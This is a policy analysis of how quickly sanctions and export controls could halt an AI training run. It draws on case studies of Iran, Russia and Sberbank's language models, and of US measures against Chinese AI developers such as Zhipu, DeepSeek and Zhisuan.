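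Sanctions could still produce some quick results. In August the United States began a campaign against businesses and countries that kept dealing with Iran. It included sanctions on 27 Iranian airlines, and by mid-October five countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Oman, had suspended flights by Iranian carriers, according to Infobae. That is fast enough to matter during a training run, but a developer whose chips are already installed doesn't depend on flights.

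The blockade cut Iran's seaborne crude exports to zero in September, according to The National's *Report casts doubt on US economic pressure forcing Iranian concessions* (2026). Few financial sanctions could reduce a country's income as much, but talks were still deadlocked at the start of December. A 133-day training run that began when the United States reimposed the blockade in July would have ended in November or December.

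The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial firms, doubts that economic pressure alone will force major concessions. Iran's leaders have repeatedly accepted hardship when they thought their survival was at stake. They would also want confidence that nuclear limits would bring lasting relief, including access to frozen assets. The United States won't end the blockade without security gains it can verify. The institute thinks more pressure may therefore strengthen Iran's resistance, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran economy to shrink 9% in 2026-27 as oil exports fall* (2026). It still expects the two sides to reach an agreement eventually.

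Nobody outside Iran can now measure the effect of sanctions on the nuclear programme. Reuters (2026) reported that the IAEA's assessment in June 2026 was little changed after three months of war. In November inspectors still couldn't locate the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Sanctions and bombing may have prevented Iran from rebuilding, or Iran may be rebuilding where inspectors can't see.

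### Whether a year is enough

Before the 2015 agreement was signed, critics including former CIA director Michael Hayden and Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued that a year's warning was too short. Inspectors would need time to confirm a suspicious finding, and Iran could dispute it or delay access. Intelligence agencies would then have to agree on what the finding meant, and governments on what to do. Any sanctions would need more time to take effect.

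Supporters replied that this underestimated the inspections. IAEA staff were on site almost every day before June 2025, and Iran would have struggled to hide an attempt to enrich to weapons grade at a declared plant for more than a few weeks. Snapback would speed up the political decision. The year also covered only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a first weapon, so governments would have some extra time before Iran had a usable bomb.

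The record since 2006 mostly supports the critics on sanctions. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December, more than ten months later. Without snapback, the decision alone could have used up most of the year. In September 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3, but according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any new measure.

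Suppose everything goes well, and inspectors detect the breach in one month and snapback takes another. If the sanctions then work as fast as they did after the Swift ban, Iran stops expanding its programme 17 months later, which is 19 months after the breach. The breakout time was 12 months, so sanctions would have had to change Iran's policy within ten months, and they didn't do that in either of the main sanctions periods.

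Supporters could defend the one-year breakout time because it left time for other responses, including force, and because Iran's leaders might never try to break out if they expected to be caught. Iran's restraint in the year after the American withdrawal, while it still hoped for economic help from Europe, gives the second argument some support. Both arguments are weaker for AI. A coalition that has ruled out force would have only sanctions and diplomacy, and a 133-day run would give it little more than a third of the time that negotiators sought with Iran. The coalition would also start without inspectors in the data centre.

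## Russia since 2022: frozen reserves, third-country banks and a sanctioned bank that trains language models

Russia became by far the largest economy under heavy sanctions after it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within four days, Western governments cut its central bank off from about half its reserves. Nearly two years later, the United States threatened to sanction the foreign banks through which Russia paid for its imports. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, has continued to train language models under a full US asset freeze.

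### Half the reserves gone in four days

On Saturday 26 February, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using the reserves it held with them. The American ban took effect on Monday. They and their allies immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's $630 billion in reserves. They acted quickly partly because they had been preparing sanctions for months, while Russian troops gathered at the border. A halt coalition could prepare in the same way, but the start of a training run would be much harder to spot than an invasion.

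A dollar cost about 80 roubles before the invasion and about 120 by 11 March. The central bank more than doubled its interest rate, to 20%, and the government ordered exporters to convert 80% of their foreign earnings into roubles. Within six weeks of the freeze the dollar was back at about 80 roubles, and by the end of June it was just over 50. A 133-day training run that began on the day of the American ban would have ended on 11 July, when the rouble was stronger than before the war.

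Russia recovered quickly largely because it was still earning money. Oil and gas prices had risen, and the EU didn't ban Russian crude shipped by sea until December 2022. Van den Herik and van Bergeijk argue in *Sanctions against Russia* that until early 2023 the reserve freeze was the only really important measure, because the others covered too few people, companies and banks. But the freeze took away Russia's savings without stopping its income. A developer in the same position would lose its foreign deposits, but customers or a government at home would keep paying it.

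After the sanctions of 2014, Russia tried to prepare for more by more than doubling its hard-currency reserves, according to Drezner's *How not to sanction*, but it left about half of the money where the coalition could freeze it. A developer that expects sanctions would probably learn from this and move its cash home before they are imposed.

The economy also shrank much less than forecasters expected. In April 2022 the IMF predicted a fall of about 9% for the year, and a year later it put the actual fall at about 2%. Van den Herik and van Bergeijk point out that before the invasion the IMF had expected growth of 3%, so the war and the sanctions together reduced growth by about five percentage points. That figure understates the harm to civilians, because GDP includes the production of rockets and shells.

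### Weapons production rose anyway

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia's military spending rose from about 4% of GDP in 2021 to about 7% in 2024. In early 2024 NATO officials thought Russia was making about three million artillery shells a year, nearly three times as many as the United States and Europe combined. Manufacturing as a whole, including civilian goods, grew by 8.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2024, according to wiiw's *Are Western trade sanctions effective?* (2024).

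Russia found advanced components much harder to make than shells. *Behind the Scenes* (Sher, 2024) reports that it could produce chips only with 65-nanometre technology, which is decades old, and still made too few optical devices. Russia had apparently tried to stockpile. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands, its main supplier, jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December.

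Van Bergeijk and Dizaji applied the kind of statistical model they had used for Iran to an energy boycott of Russia. It predicted that the boycott would put significant downward pressure on military spending per head for two years, and that the effect would reverse after seven. Actual spending rose sharply in those two years. Russia might have spent even more without sanctions, so the rise doesn't refute the model, but it does show that such a model is little help in predicting whether a determined government will cut its most important programme.

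Drezner compares the sanctions on Russia with those on Iraq in the 1990s and Iran after 2018, both of which he considers catastrophic failures. In all three cases, the sanctioning governments imposed heavy costs without making clear what the target had to do to end them. The demands on Iraq ranged from returning looted Kuwaiti property to giving up chemical weapons, while American officials privately hoped for a coup. In its first statement on the Russian sanctions, the G7 promised to keep imposing costs that would isolate Russia further. Drezner's criticism is a reason for a halt agreement to specify exactly when sanctions would end.

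The comparison is less discouraging about whether sanctions can restrain a weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators learned that Iraq had abandoned its unconventional weapons programmes during the 1990s, and that sanctions had blocked materials it would have needed to revive them. Saddam Hussein didn't want his neighbours to know the programmes had ended, so he never proved it, and foreign governments thought the sanctions were failing. A developer that secretly stopped training might likewise want its rivals to think it was still ahead, and the coalition would then keep punishing it for a run that had already stopped.

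### A threat to foreign banks

The first export controls hurt Russia's arms industry quickly but only for a while. Governments share a list of 50 "high-priority" goods that Russia needs for weapons, such as chips, navigation equipment and machine tools. Risinger and colleagues find that Russian imports of these goods fell by well over half straight after the invasion, then began to recover by late 2022 as Chinese suppliers stepped in.

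By 2023 the controls seemed to be losing much of their effect. The Kyiv School of Economics' research institute (KSE 2024) counted $8.77 billion of high-priority imports in the first ten months of that year, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Risinger and colleagues at the same institute estimate that imports have been down by more than half for an extended period. Much of the difference is probably because they rely on reports from Russia's trading partners, which miss many indirect shipments. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs data and found that imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%, but Russia replaced enough of them from elsewhere that its total imports of those products fell by only 27% through 2023.

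On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that allowed the Treasury to sanction foreign banks for serving Russia's military industry. Such measures usually apply only to those who know what they are dealing with, but Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal reported in *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows* that this order had no such condition. A bank could therefore lose its access to dollars over a payment whose purpose it had misunderstood. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy treasury secretary, told them that large foreign banks soon began asking for meetings to find out how to keep that access.

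Chinese banks began to act within weeks. In January at least two state-owned banks were reviewing their Russian business, according to Bloomberg's *China Banks Tighten Curbs on Russia After US Sanctions Order*. New Silk Road Discovery's *Three of China’s Big Four state banks have stopped accepting payments* (2024) cites a consultant who told the newspaper Izvestia that three of China's four largest banks had stopped accepting payments from sanctioned Russian banks at the start of the year.

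The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Boasts* (2024) describes a businessman in Izhevsk who was buying machine-tool equipment from China. In December his Chinese bank told him it would no longer handle payments for goods on a banned list. Several weeks later it stopped all dealings with Russia, whatever the product or currency. Switching to Russian or Chinese payment systems didn't help, because the bank's Western partners could still ask to see its records. By the end of March Chinese banks were sending back about 80% of Russian payments, according to an anonymous business source.

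Turkish and Gulf banks reacted at about the same time. AML Intelligence (2024) reported that banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had increased their checks, and a trading source said problems with oil payments had returned in December. A source in Cyprus Mail's *Turkish-Russian trade hit by fresh US sanctions threat* (2024) said Turkish banks were so nervous about accepting Russian money that Turkey's machinery exports to Russia had stopped altogether. The machines were civilian but resembled military equipment.

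The trade figures below draw on Mind's *Turkey has cut off almost half of its supplies to Russia* (2024), Hayatsever's *Turkey's Feb exports to Russia down 34% from year earlier* (2024), Sher, The Moscow Times, and *Russia's weak spot* (2024) by OSW, a Warsaw research centre.

| Month (2024) | Exports to Russia | Level |
|---|---|---|
| January | All Turkish goods | 39% below a year earlier |
| February | All Turkish goods | 33% below a year earlier |
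| March | All Chinese goods | nearly 16% below a year earlier |
| By early May | Chinese high-priority goods | over $300 million a month, down from over $600 million in December |
| May to July | All Chinese goods | about the same as a year earlier |
| August | All Chinese goods | 10% above a year earlier |

A 133-day training run that began on the day of the order would have ended on 3 May 2024, when the disruption was close to its worst. Secondary sanctions can therefore work within the time a run takes. The figure for high-priority goods somewhat overstates the effect, though, because December 2023 was an unusually strong month.

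Indian exports fell even more steeply later that year. India had begun selling Russia large amounts of one category of high-priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. In July 2024 Adeyemo reportedly wrote to India's banking association with an implied threat. Monthly sales still rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues see this mainly as evidence of the power of secondary sanctions, although the two countries were also trying to balance their trade. The threat may have worked so well because Adeyemo addressed it to particular banks about particular goods.

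### Threats can hurt before anyone carries them out

Trade had already fallen by late February 2024, although the United States hadn't yet sanctioned any foreign bank under the December order. *Threat of Sanctions* (2025), by Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, studies Russia's imports in the first two years of the war and suggests that threats often reduce trade before sanctions are imposed. Governments banned different products in different months, so the study compares imports of goods that were about to come under sanctions with other imports. It allows for changes in each supplying country and in demand for each product.

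Goods that governments banned after April 2022 had begun to disappear from trade with Russia many months before the bans. Importers could often guess which bans were coming, because once one country banned a product, others tended to follow. Imports also fell when other countries had banned a product but the supplying country never did. By one estimate, the bans imposed after April 2022 and the fear of further ones cost Russia almost $36 billion of imports over 2022 and 2023, or about six weeks' worth. Two thirds of that loss came from goods that were under threat of a ban but never banned.

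The threat reduced trade in any one product less than a ban did, but it affected far more products. A coalition could therefore gain a lot by being vague about which suppliers it will punish next. This is consistent with Drezner's advice about clear demands, because the coalition can tell the developer exactly what it must do while leaving banks unsure what would get them punished.

But imports of the goods banned in the first wave, in March and April 2022, hadn't fallen in advance, perhaps because few companies had expected an invasion. A developer's suppliers might be equally slow to react to a halt agreement if they doubted anyone would enforce it.

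### New ways to pay

Russian importers soon found other ways to pay. OSW describes companies that opened accounts abroad through subsidiaries, hired middlemen with no formal link to Russia, or used online platforms to find exporters who already had "clean" yuan in China. Some paid in cash, gold or cryptocurrency, and a few tried barter. The Shanghai branch of VTB, a Russian state bank, handled many payments until the United States sanctioned it in June 2024. Small banks near the Russian border then took over some of these payments, but they had far less capacity.

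Trade in high-priority goods recovered more slowly than trade in general. Chinese sales of these goods were rising again by July 2024, about six and a half months after the order, according to China-Russia Report's *China's militarily-sensitive exports to Russia are evolving* (2024). Sales of equipment for making and testing electronics were particularly strong. Sales of the most sensitive chips stayed below their pre-war level, although exporters may have disguised some shipments.

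Payments became more expensive and took longer, and small and medium-sized companies suffered most. Large companies had the lawyers and accountants to find new channels. Any developer able to assemble a frontier cluster could almost certainly do the same, especially if its government helped.

Trade between China and Russia reached a record $244.8 billion in 2024, but it grew by only about 2%, after growing by 26.3% the year before, according to The Moscow Times. Russian imports of industrial equipment fell by roughly half in 2024, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site. The order therefore had a lasting effect on some goods, even though its effect on total trade faded within months.

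The United States had to keep adding sanctions to maintain the pressure. When it sanctioned Gazprombank, another large lender, in late 2024 and then dozens of trading companies in early 2025, Chinese banks blocked payments again, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Chinese banks again block payments to Russia following tougher US sanctions* (2025). In *Dropping the Baton* (2025), the minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees counted 141 American announcements of new listings and controls against Russia between February 2022 and January 2025, about one a week, and none in the next six months. The staff were Democrats criticising President Trump, but their count is simple to check.

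The same report describes two newer channels. In a system called the China Track, large Russian banks use middlemen in friendly countries to offset incoming payments against outgoing ones, so less money has to cross the border. A Russian bank and a sanctioned businessman also launched a cryptocurrency token, and $9.3 billion moved through it in about four months. By comparison, a developer would need about $125 million to pay for staff and electricity over a 133-day training run.

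The payment disruption of early 2024 could have mattered a lot to a developer still buying hardware, but one that had taken delivery in December 2023 would hardly have noticed it. A Chinese supplier might have gone unpaid from January until the summer, which is longer than the training run. Litnarovych, in *UAE Banks Crack Down on Russian Payments, Citing Sanctions Pressure*, reports that Ukraine's foreign intelligence service later claimed that banks in the Emirates were rejecting payments for server equipment.

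### The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil

The United States acted more forcefully against Russia's oil income in 2025. On 22 October it froze the American assets of Rosneft and Lukoil, the country's two largest oil companies, and threatened foreign banks that dealt with them. It gave the companies' customers until 21 November to wind down most business with them.

Companies reacted about as fast as a government could expect, and buyers acted before the deadline. Within about a day, Chinese state oil companies suspended purchases of seaborne Russian oil, and Indian refiners prepared to cut theirs. On 27 October Lukoil said it would sell its foreign assets. The trading company Gunvor agreed to buy them but withdrew on 6 November after the US Treasury objected.

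The sanctions reduced the Russian state's revenue within about three months, but Russia kept fighting. Oil and gas revenue in January 2026 was about half that of a year earlier, although a lower oil price and a stronger rouble also contributed to the fall. A 133-day training run that began on the day of the sanctions would have ended on 4 March 2026.

By then the war with Iran had begun, and oil was becoming scarce. *Russia Sanctions 2026* (2026), by the compliance software company Sanction Scanner, reports that by April the United States had temporarily reopened part of the market for Russian oil because of the war. When a coalition member relaxes sanctions because of a crisis elsewhere, there is little time to restore them before a training run ends.

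Russia can also draw on savings to offset lost income. The National Wealth Fund, which the government uses to cover deficits, fell from $116.5 billion in February 2022 to under $53 billion in July 2025, according to *The Evolution of the US Russia Sanctions Regime* by the Free Russia Foundation, a group that campaigns against the Russian government. This is a serious decline for a country fighting a large war, but $53 billion would pay the running costs of a 100,000-chip cluster, at $28 million a month, for more than 150 years.

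### Sberbank's chips and models

The United States put Sberbank under full blocking sanctions on 6 April 2022. The EU had at first spared the bank but cut it off from Swift in June.

Sberbank already had two supercomputers built by Nvidia. Christofari, which opened in 2019, had 1,200 V100 chips. Christofari Neo followed in November 2021 with 792 of the newer A100s. Together they had a peak speed of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/250 that of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

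In April 2023, a year after the listing, Sberbank began testing GigaChat, its rival to ChatGPT. The underlying model, ruGPT-3.5, had 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to Sberbank's published description, training took about 45 days on 512 V100s, then about 20 days on 200 A100s. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation, training used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/150 of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

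The bank kept improving its models. It released GigaChat 2 in March 2025 and described the largest version as comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. In November 2025 it published a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters but uses only about 36 billion to process each token, or piece of text. Its design closely resembles DeepSeek-V3's.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP for each active parameter and each token of training text. If Sberbank used 14 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek did for V3, then

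6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is again about 150 times less than the frontier, this time Grok 3. Both ratios are rough, and the second depends on an assumed amount of text. But they suggest that after two and a half years under sanctions, Sberbank was about as far behind in computing power as at the start, even though the frontier's computing power had grown a lot.

The two old supercomputers would have needed about 220 days for a run of that size, even if every chip had been available and suitable. Sberbank has other uses for them, and the V100s are poorly suited to such a large model, so it had probably obtained newer chips. Some newer chips were reaching Russia. Press reports based on trade data said that an Indian drug company shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Such servers hold eight AI chips each, so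 the total would be nearly 9,000 chips. It isn't clear who ended up with the servers. The shipments came when banks were supposedly most nervous about Russian payments.

### Why Sberbank is still behind

Sberbank's managers mostly blame the shortage of chips. Its chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. Alexander Vedyakhin, his first deputy, has put Russia six to nine months behind the United States and China, and argued that clever algorithms can make up for some of the missing computing power. Managers have a reason to understate the gap, but models can lag by only months even when the gap in computing power is very large, because followers can copy published designs.

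A lack of money explains little of the gap. Sberbank's profit fell by nearly 80% in 2022 but reached a record 1.5 trillion roubles, or about $18 billion, in 2023. Five percent of that would have covered 30,000 H100s at about $30,000 each. A run the size of GigaChat 3's would take about three days on those chips. The bank evidently had no way to buy a much larger cluster.

Financial sanctions probably weren't the main limit on Sberbank's supply of chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, a month before the full freeze on Sberbank, and American export controls would have blocked Nvidia's best chips anyway. The freeze made smuggling harder, since sellers and their banks had more to fear from an order by Sberbank than from one by an ordinary Russian buyer. The freeze may well have limited Sberbank to thousands of new chips rather than tens of thousands, but there is no good way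 to separate its effect from that of the export controls.

Staff losses may also have slowed Sberbank. Russia's digital ministry estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, left the country in 2022. Many were escaping the war or conscription, so sanctions explain only part of the loss. Sberbank still had enough skilled staff to train a model with 702 billion parameters, so staffing is unlikely to be its main constraint.

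Much of the gap between Sberbank and OpenAI existed before the sanctions. In 2021 Sberbank's largest language model had 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, which OpenAI had finished the year before. Sberbank's Christofari Neo supercomputer had 792 A100s when it opened, and OpenAI used about 25,000 to train GPT-4 the following year. Sberbank was never a frontier developer, so the sanctions more plausibly stopped a rich company from catching up than set back a leading one.

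That would be a success for a coalition that wants to limit the number of frontier developers, but it is much weaker evidence that a freeze can stop a training run on chips the developer already has. Sberbank trained GigaChat 3 more than two years after the United States froze the bank's assets, and it had been cut off from Swift for almost as long.

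## Zhipu, DeepSeek and Zhisuan: United States measures against Chinese AI developers

Sberbank was never close to the frontier, but several Chinese developers are close enough to worry US officials. In January 2025 the United States put one of them, Zhipu, on the Entity List. It planned to add DeepSeek too but held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan, a start-up founded by an engineer who had stolen trade secrets from Google. Only the measures against Zhisuan were financial sanctions. The other two cases are therefore weak evidence about the effects of freezing a developer's money, but better evidence about how long the US government takes to decide and what Chinese developers run short of first.

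### Zhipu kept raising money and releasing models

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List on 15 January 2025. The department said their research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this and said the listing would have no substantial effect on its business.

Zhipu had no legal way to import the best chips even before the listing, because Nvidia had needed an American licence to ship H100s to China since 2022. The listing extended the licence requirement to other American goods, software and technology, but Zhipu could still raise money. In March 2025 it raised 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou, and in January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong for about $560 million.

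Zhipu also kept releasing models. The first five rows below come from its own announcements. The last two come from a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which is based largely on anonymous sources.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | unknown |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | about the same | can run on chips from Cambricon, a Chinese designer |
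| December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | about the same | unknown |
| January 2026 | GLM-Image | far fewer | trained on Huawei's Ascend chips |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion | can run on Huawei and other Chinese chips |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | about 750 billion | unknown |
| planned for November 2026, late | GLM-5.5 | about 3 trillion | unknown |

Zhipu has been more open about running its models on Chinese chips than about training them on those chips. The clearest exception is GLM-Image, an image generator, but it is much smaller than Zhipu's main language models, so it provides little evidence about whether Huawei's chips could sustain a frontier training run.

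Zhipu's training runs are still small by American standards. According to its own description, GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters to process each token, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb applied to Sberbank's model gives

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about twice the estimate for GigaChat 3 and about 1/67 of the computing power xAI used for Grok 3 a year earlier. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, and computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, but it released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap, which gives it a reason to make that claim.

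The first reported delay to a Zhipu flagship came 22 months after the listing, and the listing doesn't seem to have caused it. One of Reuters' sources blamed American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers. The same source thought new American limits on computing abroad could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

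### DeepSeek and a decision that nobody published

An American interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not publish the decision. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) that the listings of more than 100 other companies had also been approved but not published. At least 75 of the companies awaiting publication were Chinese firms in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI.

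According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which American defence, car and chip companies need. The Commerce Department didn't directly answer questions about the delay. It had added nobody to the list since October 2025, a gap that the supply-chain researcher Philip Luck called the longest in more than a decade.

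A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in South-east Asia. The delay came after the committee had accepted the case for listing, which is the part of the decision that depends on evidence.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and updated a lighter version that October, according to AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). V4 came after the committee's approval. V3.1 (August 2025) and V3.2 (December 2025) may have too, depending on when in 2025 the committee met. DeepSeek therefore released between one and three main models while the decision was pending.

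DeepSeek was apparently still unlisted in early December 2026. The Commerce Department added seven companies on 23 November, as Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, but DeepSeek was not among them. Even if the committee approved the listing as late as 31 December 2025, DeepSeek had remained unlisted for 327 days by 23 November, long enough for two 133-day training runs and nearly half of a third.

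The delay may not have helped DeepSeek much, because the general controls on China already covered the chips it most wanted. One of Reuters' sources thought listings mattered more for obscure companies, whose suppliers may not know what the companies do, but DeepSeek is well known to chip suppliers. The same delay would weaken a coalition's asset freeze more, because the developer could use the time to move its money home.

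The United States did take a smaller step against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove them from their systems. Military and intelligence systems fall under separate rules. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Federal Register, the government's official journal, was due to publish the order on 20 October, 88 days after its date. DeepSeek may lose some American customers as a result, but the order does not restrict its bank accounts or chip supply.

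### Megaspeed and who holds the pen

The United States took even longer to list Megaspeed, the main company in the November listings. It began investigating the Singapore data centre company in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, which Megaspeed denies. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list the following month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, about 17 months before the government listed it. Nvidia had a lot to lose and, like banks that drop risky customers early, acted before the law required it to.

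Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and War Departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Bessent was defending his side of a public argument, but if his account is right, one reluctant department could delay a measure that the others supported. The listing came only after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had publicized the case.

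Even then, officials and outside experts disagreed about what the listing did. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, pointed out that it lacked the usual extension to foreign-made goods containing American technology, and a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's processors. The Commerce Department says that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now illegal. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule on AI chips closes most of the gap.

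All of this happened within one government, and a halt coalition would need several governments to agree. No legal deadline forced the Commerce Department to decide on DeepSeek or Megaspeed, so the political stage of the delay could last as long as the government was reluctant to act.

### Zhisuan and the money behind it

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying the company's confidential files in May 2022. The files described how Google's AI chips work and how software joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. By May 2023 he had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology while still working at Google. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, a copy of a Justice Department release.

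A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. A judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges, upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets, and sentenced him to about a year in prison. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan on 19 October 2026, more than two and a half years after the first charges, which is long enough for a developer to complete seven 133-day training runs.

The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country's security or economy. The government didn't use it until 24 February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian broker of hacking tools and two others, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*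 (2026). The delay over Zhisuan may therefore have come partly from officials' unfamiliarity with a new law and partly from waiting for the trial.

It isn't clear that anyone's assets are frozen. The Russian news agency Prime reported that day that OFAC had put Zhisuan and four related companies on its sanctions list, but not every OFAC listing involves a freeze. *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says only that the measures "may include" an asset freeze and banking restrictions. The act doesn't require a freeze for companies, because it lets the president choose from several sanctions, including limits on loans, investment and exports. In the February case, OFAC froze assets by using a separate order on cybercrime alongside the act.

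The other four companies were MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, and three of its affiliates. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the State Department said that Ding had promised to replicate Google's infrastructure when he applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme, and that the firm gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. The act could apply to an investor with such a stake because it stands to gain from the theft. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan.

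MiraclePlus responded within a day, saying on 20 October that it was already in talks to have the sanctions lifted. A fund that wants to sell its holdings to international investors has much more to lose from sanctions than a small start-up with few foreign dealings, and two of the companies MiraclePlus has backed are considering share listings in Hong Kong. Threatening investors with sanctions might therefore deter the next deal quickly, but it could do little about seed money that Zhisuan had probably received and spent years before.

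MiraclePlus's investments are also small, usually $300,000 for a 7% stake, according to Freedom Bunker's *US Blacklists Sam Altman’s Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026), a weak source that reposts commentary. That $300,000 would pay for about eight hours of electricity and staff at a 100,000-chip cluster. A 7% stake would also be far too small for OFAC's 50% rule to extend a freeze on MiraclePlus to the companies it backs.

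Zhisuan made software to help others train models, and there is no sign that it trained a frontier model itself. Its case shows how long a financial sanction can take when officials wait for the courts, but not how such a sanction would affect a developer with a large cluster.

### The threat of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese companies' covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony" and promised countermeasures if the United States substantially harmed China's interests. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

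The accusations became more specific in September, when Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. American security agencies named those three along with DeepSeek, MiniMax and StepFun, and said the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

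A 133-day training run that began on the day of Bessent's threat would have ended on 2 December. By then the United States had apparently sanctioned nobody for distillation. The October sanctions concerned the files Ding took from Google. The November listings included a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but the stated reason was the risk that it would divert chips, which Alibaba denies ever doing.

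There is also little sign that the threat changed anyone's behaviour. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its latest model, Kimi K3. If the source is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's technical defences slowed Moonshot and Zhipu within months, while the US government was still deciding whether to use sanctions.

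Those defences mostly affect the training that follows the main run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the defences would probably delay intermediate releases first. He said limits on renting chips abroad would do more to hold back the large training runs behind new flagship models.

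### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data centre. On 19 November 2026, a new Commerce Department rule began requiring a licence for such rentals when the computing power exceeds that of about 750 H100s. The rule counts as an export control in this report, even though no hardware crosses the Chinese border.

The threshold is low enough to prevent a frontier run. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take nearly 49 years to perform the computation used to train Grok 3. But a developer could still train a fairly capable model without permission, because in 133 days the same chips could perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, half of what Zhipu used for GLM-5.

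Companies reacted quickly. By 26 November Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same person thought its next flagship might slip to the middle of 2027, and said that computing capacity available in China couldn't make up for the loss.

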